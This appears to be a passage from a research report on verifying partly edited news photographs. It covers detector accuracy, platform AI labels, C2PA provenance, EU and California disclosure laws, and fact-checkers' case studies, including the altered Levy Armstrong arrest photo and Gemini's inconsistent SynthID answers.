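The programs caught about four in five of the tampered photographs but also raised many false alarms. The tampering included copied, replaced or removed objects and edited faces. If a newsroom checked 100 photographs, ten of them partly edited, an investigator using Forensically would flag about eight of the ten at these rates, along with 27 of the 90 real ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. With InVID & WeVerify, seven in eight would be wrong.

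The sample is small, and its counts are inconsistent. The paper lists 63 fakes in this set but reports results for 72, of which 53 were generated and 19 tampered. The explanation for the false alarms is still plausible, because recompression and resizing also disturb the traces that these programs measure. In one example, Forensically's search for copied regions marked large parts of a building because the building's texture repeats. Courthouse stonework could easily produce the same result, and a checker might then conclude that someone had cloned part of the steps.

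The researchers also tested three automatic classifiers on another 150 pictures. The classifiers correctly identified at least 92% of the real pictures but missed 30 to 52% of the fakes. The fakes closest to partial edits were ten face swaps, of which the classifiers caught seven, nine and seven. That is better than the New York Times' result, but the faces probably filled much of the frame, unlike the mayor's. An experienced investigator who looked at the same 150 pictures using only zoom got 94% right, against 79% for the best classifier. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time.

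That investigator relied on oddities such as mismatched eyes, misshapen teeth and abrupt transitions between skin and hair. Adding tears cleanly might leave none of these, so the investigator's score on other kinds of fakes is a poor predictor of how often people would notice the tears.

### Labels on social platforms

Most viewers will never upload a picture to a detector, so if they learn about an edit, it will probably be from a label the platform applied after reading the metadata or watermark in the uploaded file. Indicator has tested these labels twice. In its first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%.

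For the second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026) compared the results with each file's metadata to work out what each platform reads. Meta's AI records the source type in ordinary photo metadata, in a field that IPTC defined. Google and OpenAI record it in a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the specification.

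| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Metadata read, according to IPTC |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifest, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but only OpenAI's simpler manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

Whether a post received a label depended largely on whether the company that made the picture and the platform that showed it used the same format. LinkedIn, for example, recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which accounts for its 67%. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. The upload device also made a difference.

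These files were wholly generated, and Indicator did not try to hide their origin. The same mismatches would affect a partly edited photograph. An editor that follows C2PA's guidance would also record the picture of the crying mayor as a composite made partly with AI, using a different code from the one for wholly generated pictures. A platform has to recognise that code and then decide whether a partial edit deserves a label. The audited rates are therefore probably an upper limit for edited photographs.

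### Content Credentials after an upload

A platform can read a manifest without passing it on to viewers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a video that reporters generated in October 2025 using OpenAI's Sora. They confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and identified the video as AI-generated, then posted the file to eight major platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed any notice, the words "Altered or synthetic content", which viewers could see only by opening the video's description.

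The test used only one file, but that matters less than it would in a test of a detector, because a platform usually processes every upload of a given type in much the same way. A bigger limitation is that the file was a video, and platforms handle photographs separately. The test is also more than a year old. If platforms treat photographs as they treated the video, their readers can't inspect the newspaper's signed record for the calm courthouse photograph, even in the newspaper's own post, or the stranger's record for the crying version.

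A platform may have read a photograph's credentials even if they are missing from a downloaded copy. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

Few pictures on news sites carry manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports running results from a program that collects pictures, mainly from news sites around the world, and checks each for a manifest. By 1 July 2026, it had examined 6,845 pictures and found manifests in 15, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to a file that had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a delivery network re-encodes a picture.

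Four of the 15 pictures came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker or newspaper was among the signers, but the program records only who issued the signing certificate, and a picture with an Adobe signature could also contain an older camera record. The chain described for the courthouse photograph, from the camera to the newspaper to the reader, was therefore very rare or absent in this sample.

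For now, a checker cannot conclude anything from a news photograph's lack of credentials. The crawl covers only websites, so it would miss any manifests that pictures carry inside newsrooms but lose before publication. A newspaper can also keep signed originals in its archive and produce one in a dispute.

### Meta's label and retouched photographs

Platforms can also put AI labels on real photographs. In 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" when their files contained standard signals from AI tools. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that many Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched. A real photograph could get the label because the photographer had used a generative tool to erase a speck of dust.

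Most people would take "Made with AI" to describe the whole picture, and Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. The new label, unlike the old one, is accurate on a retouched photograph, but it applies equally to a fully generated image and so tells viewers less.

Meta later began labeling edited pictures differently from generated ones. In April 2026, its help page on identifying AI content said that a picture gets the label on the post if its signals show that AI created it. If the signals show only that AI modified it, the post has no visible label, and viewers have to open a menu to learn about the change. This spares the photographer who removed some dust a visible label, but someone scrolling past the crying mayor would also see none, even if the stranger's software had recorded the edit and Instagram had read the record.

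The signals in the two files may be identical, so Meta can't easily treat the pictures differently. Meta has a separate rule for advertisements, and applies "AI info" to those with images that generative tools created or "significantly edited", such as by adding a new background. A campaign ad with the crying picture might therefore get a label that an ordinary post would not.

On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook changed their rules again. They now require people to label realistic AI-generated images, and they limit the reach of posts that lack a required label. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Dupré (2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. Creators can add the label or ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake.

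Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, describes Instagram's change as tougher enforcement of an existing requirement. The requirement seems to be new for photographs, because in April Meta's help page applied it to realistic video and audio but not to images. The page used a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of an image that needed no label.

It is less clear how the new rule applies to partial edits. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) describes it as covering realistic images "made or edited with AI", while Dupré reports that minimally edited images don't need a label. The mayor's tears change about 4% of the frame, so they are a minimal edit if Meta judges by area but a major one if it judges by meaning. The stranger has no reason to label the picture, so in practice the rule depends on Meta detecting the edit. Instagram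 labelled only 14% of Indicator's wholly generated images in March, and partly edited ones should be harder to detect.

A label would still not lead viewers to the calm photograph, but details about its origin might. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, called on Meta to provide details about the origin of media at scale, using provenance standards, and to develop better labelling methods. If Meta displayed the ingredients listed in a manifest, a viewer could open the newspaper's version beside the altered one.

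### What the law requires for edited pictures

Two laws introduced duties for AI companies on 2 August 2026. The California AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative systems that are accessible in the state and have at least a million monthly users. They must offer a free public tool that shows whether their own system created or altered an image, video or audio file. This duty covers the image of the crying mayor if a covered company's tool added the tears. Indicator and WITNESS concluded that the seven companies without a detector were apparently not complying with their current duties.

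Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has covered systems already on the market, but it doesn't require each provider to run a public detector. According to Indicator, only the 82 companies and organisations that signed the relevant section of a voluntary code of practice agreed to build one.

Article 50(2) covers manipulated as well as generated output, so it applies to partial edits. However, providers don't have to mark output when their system has an assistive function for standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Removing dust should qualify for this exemption, but making a calm woman cry should not, even if it changes few pixels, because it changes what the picture means. Whether an edit changes the meaning is a better test than how much of the picture it covers, and Meta would have avoided annoying many photographers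 if it had used this test for its first label.

It is hard to build software that marks only the edits that matter, because the same brush or text box can remove dust or add tears, and the program would have to judge each result. If a provider marks every edit to be safe, viewers can't tell from the mark whether an edit matters, and if it exempts edits below a certain size, it will miss changes such as added tears.

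Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes altered images of real people that would falsely appear authentic, so it covers the picture of the crying mayor. However, the duty falls only on "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A political consultant who posted the picture for a client would have to disclose the edit, but a private citizen who posted it for personal reasons would not. EBU Spotlight's statement that all AI-generated or modified content has needed a label in the EU since 2 August is therefore too broad.

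Neither law requires a tool to mark which region it changed or to keep a link to the photograph it started from. The laws help show that AI was involved, but only when the stranger uses a tool whose maker complies. Neither law covers a splice made by hand from the funeral photograph.

The Washington Post reported that a California law signed in October 2025 would make large platforms display information about whether content was altered or generated with AI. The Post expected this to start in 2026, but the law, AB 853, sets the date at 1 January 2027. From then on, large platforms must also not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as technically feasible. If the platforms comply, a reader in California should be able to check the newspaper's signed record on the calm photograph, which none of the eight platforms would have allowed for the Post's video.

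## Case reports of edited news photographs

Fact-checkers examine pictures that are already circulating, and some of their articles list the tools they tried on a partly edited photograph and the result from each. The best-documented case closely resembles the imaginary example of the mayor.

### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026, US federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St. Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph on X that showed Armstrong in handcuffs with a neutral expression. At 10:54 the White House posted the same scene with a caption over it, but now her brows were furrowed, her mouth was open and tears ran down her cheeks. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested*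 (2026) adds that her skin looked darker in the White House version.

X users soon suspected an edit, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, and the post later received a Community Note, a correction written by users, that called it "digitally altered". The White House had not disclosed the change. By that afternoon, X had counted about 2.5 million views of the post, according to *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald.

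Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, overlaid the two versions with the InVID-WeVerify plugin and found that the officer's body, the background and even the pixelated blur over the officer's face were unchanged. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, also overlaid them and concluded that the White House's picture was the manipulated one. The Associated Press, in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, noted that the badge around the officer's neck and the lights shining through a curtain are in the same positions in both. Two photographs taken seconds apart would probably differ in such details.

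The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that several reverse image search tools traced the calm version to Noem's posts and the crying one to the White House account. The article doesn't name the tools or state whether searching with the crying version returned the calm one, which a fact-checker with only the altered copy would need.

The Intercept's reporters asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the picture carried Google's SynthID watermark. After they published Gemini's first answer, Google told them it couldn't reproduce that result. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three attempts at the check.

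| Attempt | SynthID mentioned in the answer | Gemini's answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|---|
| First, before publication | Yes | Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it |
| Second, a few hours after publication | No | An authentic photograph |
| Third, less than an hour later | Yes | Not made with Google AI, though another company's AI was possible |

In the first attempt, the reporters uploaded the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini reported Google's markers in the first two and identified the third as the apparent original. A working detector would return this result if someone had used a Google tool to add the tears, but a chatbot could also have guessed it from the pictures, since the woman was crying only in the first two. Gemini also attributed the markers to a change in the subject's appearance, which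 a watermark's presence can't show.

The second answer described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the one the reporters had asked about. Gemini may have mixed up the pictures or answered without running the detector. The first answer reported a SynthID watermark and the third reported none, so one of them was wrong. The Intercept could not tell which because it had no independent way to read the watermark.

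Google asked for the exact prompt, which the reporters hadn't kept, but they gave the company the files and enough detail to search its own logs. A spokesperson said that Google was trying to understand the discrepancy, and later said that she had nothing more to offer. The Intercept changed its headline and article on 24 January.

A possible explanation emerged in July. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, tested Gemini with a real photograph, a generated picture, a real video and a generated video. In each of four chats, he uploaded one real and one generated file. Each time, Gemini gave the second file the same verdict as the first. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

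This fault could explain a wrong answer in January if the reporters had already uploaded another picture in the same chat. It doesn't fit the first attempt well, because Gemini returned different results for files in a single chat, and it doesn't explain why the second answer left out SynthID. There is also no evidence that the fault existed in January. Schenk doesn't discuss the arrest photograph, and Google hasn't publicly linked the fault to it.

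It is still unclear which program made the edit. Farid told CBS News that it was probably AI, but that he couldn't tell how it was done. The digital rights group EFF quotes a New York Times report whose journalists produced nearly identical pictures with both Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. If the White House used Grok, Gemini's third answer was right. The Times also ran both photographs through the detector Resemble.AI, which classified Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. In the newspaper's later, larger test, however, most detectors classified the altered picture as real.

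Other evidence was enough to establish that the picture was false without the watermark. The overlays showed that the two versions came from one photograph and differed in the face, but they couldn't alone show which face was real. The 33-minute gap gives only the order of posting. The lawyer Jordan Kushner, who was at the arrest, said that his client had been calm. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, as Fortune (2026) reports. The White House didn't dispute the alteration, and its deputy communications director wrote that "the memes will continue".

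EFF notes that the public might never have learned what the arrest looked like if Noem hadn't posted the unaltered photograph first. Without it, a reverse search would have found no original. Levy Armstrong's video would still have contradicted the tears, but nobody could have overlaid the original and edited photographs to show exactly what had changed.

### Edited photographs of Reform UK politicians

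On 12 April 2026, Sarah Pochin, an MP for the British party Reform UK, posted a photograph of herself campaigning with local supporters, who appeared to be white. Within hours, an edited version was circulating in which the supporters appeared to be Asian. One commenter who saw it wrote that they had "gone off" the party. *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that Gemini found a SynthID watermark in the edited version. The supporters' leaflets in that version also had nonsensical text. The original was in Pochin's own post, and a party official confirmed that the other picture was fake.

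The watermark indicated that a Google tool had been used, but only the original showed that the people had been changed. Full Fact also searched for the earliest copy of the fake, which led to an account with a history of posting edited pictures of Reform politicians. Two of those pictures were edited from real photographs posted by Lee Anderson, another of the party's MPs. In one, someone had changed the supporters' apparent ethnicity and rewritten a sign to read "Reform Yookay welcomes clueless voters". Searching for copies of the altered version can therefore identify a likely distributor, unlike searching for the original.

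An edited picture showed Reform UK leader Nigel Farage at a child's hospital bedside, with captions describing a seven-year-old girl whose last wish was to meet him. Full Fact's *Picture of child with cancer edited to include Nigel Farage* traces it to a real photograph of an American boy with his father. Google's reverse image search labelled the picture "Made with Google AI", and Gemini reported a SynthID watermark. Yet the right side of the picture matched the original perfectly, according to The London Economic. A reader who relied on the label alone might have concluded that the boy didn't exist.

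In other cases, both versions were public and people argued about which came first. Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* reports that, during the campaign, Anderson claimed one of two pictures of a banner was the original. Full Fact asked Siwei Lyu, a media forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, to examine both pictures. Full Fact identified the one Anderson had called the original as the edited version, but many posts calling it real were still uncorrected when the article was published.

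Matthew Goodwin, the Reform candidate in the Gorton and Denton constituency, posted a photograph of himself outside a house with party placards in the windows. Another post then claimed that he had added the placards, and offered a picture of the same house without them as proof. Full Fact's *No, Reform UK did not edit an image of a house* concluded that the picture without placards was probably an edited copy of Goodwin's photograph.

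PA Media, which checked the same claim, ran a keyword search for the accuser's original post and found nothing. Google Street View showed a Reform sticker in the window in June 2025, and the door handle matched Goodwin's picture. The accuser's version also had irregularities behind where Goodwin had been standing.

Subtracting one picture from the other would have highlighted the placards and the candidate, but not shown whether someone had added or removed them. Anyone with good inpainting software can make a fake "original" by deleting things from a real photograph, so the checkers needed evidence from outside the two files. They used a street-level photograph taken months earlier.

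### Real scenes that carry an AI watermark

During the 2026 war with Iran, a sharp photograph circulated that showed a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand. The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in the image. They could easily have called the scene a fabrication on that evidence alone.

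A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical to the sharp one, and detectors classified the blurry copy as real. Someone had probably used an AI tool to sharpen it. The tool added false detail to the pilot's face and rendered his hands incorrectly, but the encounter did take place.

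AFP got the same SynthID result for a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The edit exaggerated the event, as the original showed a much smaller fire and smoke column and duller colours. The watermark reading was positive for both this picture and the sharpened photo of the pilot, so the fact-checkers had to find the earlier copy of each to judge how much the edit mattered.

A third picture came from a video frame. In January, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) examines a still in which he seems to hold a handgun. Gemini reported a SynthID watermark in the image, and one kneeling officer had no head. Briceño suggests that someone may have asked an AI tool to "enhance" a screenshot. Several videos from different angles settled the question by showing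 a phone in Pretti's hand before the agents tackled him. Although the object covered very little of the frame, the edit had very serious implications.

### The Princess of Wales, 2024

Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children on 10 March 2024. She had been out of public view since Christmas, and rumours about her health were spreading. Within hours the Associated Press issued a kill order, which told its clients to remove the picture. Getty, Reuters, AFP and the British agency PA also withdrew it.

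Editors at the Associated Press noticed that Princess Charlotte's left hand didn't line up with the sleeve of her sweater, and people online spotted that part of the sleeve was missing. *Princess Kate's altered photo* (Putterman, 2024) reports that forensic researchers at the University of Colorado Denver marked further mismatches. One of them, Cole Whitecotton, thought the picture might be a composite of several photographs, a common way to get the best expression from each person. The experts agreed that it didn't look AI-generated.

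All of this evidence came from looking closely at the picture. Putterman recommends reverse image search but doesn't report a result for this photograph. If the composite used several frames from one family session, a search would probably have failed, because the unused parts of those frames were private. The agencies could have answered their question directly from a C2PA record that listed each source frame as an ingredient, if the editing program had written one.

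The next day the princess apologised and acknowledged that she sometimes experimented with editing. A palace official said only that the changes were minor. The Associated Press withdrew the picture because the edit went beyond the cropping and modest colour adjustments its rules allow. It didn't suggest that the picture was fake, and it didn't have to establish whether the edit misled anyone about the family.

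A much larger withdrawal came in March 2026, when the Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected AI manipulation in some of them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, trace the pictures from newsrooms back through several agencies to the French agency Abaca Press, which had received them from the Iranian agency SalamPix. Some seem to have been entirely AI-generated, while others were altered by hand.

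In this case, tracing the pictures through their suppliers, rather than by a pixel search as in other cases, let newsrooms remove everything from one source without judging each picture. This matters because newsrooms receive so many pictures. Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster for which Baig and Kietzmann write, receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day there.

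### A genuine photograph of Mitch McConnell

On 12 July 2026 the office of Senator Mitch McConnell, who had been out of sight for weeks after a fall, released a photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Many people didn't believe it, with some calling it AI-generated and others saying it was an old or altered photograph from his 2023 hospital stay. They had some reason to be wary, because two days earlier eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) had described a fake picture of him in a hospital bed, in which Snopes fact-checkers had identified Google's watermark.

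The only documented change to the new photograph was a crop. McConnell's website used a landscape version that cut off the top and bottom and showed only a corner of the newspaper in his hand. Some users took this crop for the 2023 original, which would have made the newspaper in the fuller version look like a later addition. The site's other news pictures had the same shape, so software may have trimmed the photograph to fit.

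McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, records what the various checks returned:

- Grok's reply on X was that the photograph was "the exact same one" from April 2023. The posts that circulated such chatbot answers linked to no dated copy.
- PolitiFact, the fact-checking site for which McCullough writes, found no copy online from before 12 July. It did find Getty photographs from May 2023 in which McConnell wears the same checked shirt under a jacket, but the new picture doesn't appear to be a copy or edit of them.
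- Google's and OpenAI's watermark checks detected nothing.
- Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, analysed the pixels, and Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI generation.

The negative watermark checks are weak evidence because they cover only two companies' tools. PolitiFact also ran the Google check three days before Schenk heard that Gemini's fault was fixed. If PolitiFact had uploaded another picture earlier in the same chat, the answer could have been about that picture, though nothing suggests that this happened.

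The newspaper was better evidence, because a Washington Post reporter matched it to the Post's sports page for 12 July 2026, the day McConnell's office released the photograph. Stamm attributed the newspaper's blurred print, which people had cited as a sign of AI, to distance, viewing angle and ordinary camera compression. The cropped version left out the newspaper, the only object in the scene that could date the photograph.

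Finding no earlier copies doesn't prove that a photograph is new, and Stamm said that nothing can firmly establish when someone took a picture once it has circulated online. McConnell's office was the only source, so there was no second photograph to compare. PolitiFact rated the claims false because several independent checks agreed and the accusers had produced no earlier copy. A camera's signed record with a trusted timestamp would have helped more here than in any of the other cases, because the dispute was about the date and the photograph seems to be unedited.

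### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Fact-checkers in these cases reported SynthID in the edited pictures of Pochin, Farage, the pilot, the Erbil fire and Pretti, while Gemini gave contradictory answers about the picture of Levy Armstrong. These five detections in six cases are not a reliable success rate, because a fact-checker who finds a watermark has strong evidence to publish, while one who finds nothing has little reason to mention the attempt unless people have already accused the photograph of being AI-made, as with McConnell.

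The same selection affects searches for the original. Suppose that half of all edited news photographs have a published original, and that fact-checkers write up 90% of those cases but only 10% of the others. Every 100 edits would then lead to 45 articles about photographs with a published original and 5 about photographs without one. A reader of the articles would think that 90% of edited photographs had a published original, when only half did.

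Some successes also go unreported. A picture editor who finds the calm version in the paper's archive and rejects the crying one has nothing to publish, and neither does a platform whose fingerprint match blocks a known fake. Edits that nobody questions are missing too, and they are the most important failures. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector* similarly criticizes a study that measured AI-generated disinformation from fact-checkers' articles. Producing such pictures takes much less work than checking them, so the study's count was bound to be too low.

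From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about the claims they were checking. Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months but doesn't give the total number of answers, so its trial doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong. In one case, someone had added a film crew to a genuine photograph of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, out running, and Grok said the edited image was real.

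Full Fact's *Image of Andy Burnham running has been edited to include film crew* compares the fake with the PA Media photograph it resembles. In the fake, a parked black car is reddish and faces the other way, so the software probably redrew more than the foreground. Google objected that Full Fact's trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the picture files. Both objections matter for estimating how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer, but they don't change the answers Full Fact recorded.

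Results can also depend on which copy a checker tests. When Full Fact examined a fully AI-generated picture of the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Google's reverse image search flagged some copies as made with Google AI but not others. Cropping, filters or screenshots might explain the difference. Most fact-checks of partial edits report one result for one file, so they can't show whether another copy would have given a different result.

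The Intercept tested more than one copy and repeated its check only after Google questioned the first answer. It kept the files and screenshots of all three replies. Without the original prompt, though, nobody outside Google can repeat the first attempt exactly, and Gemini has changed since January.
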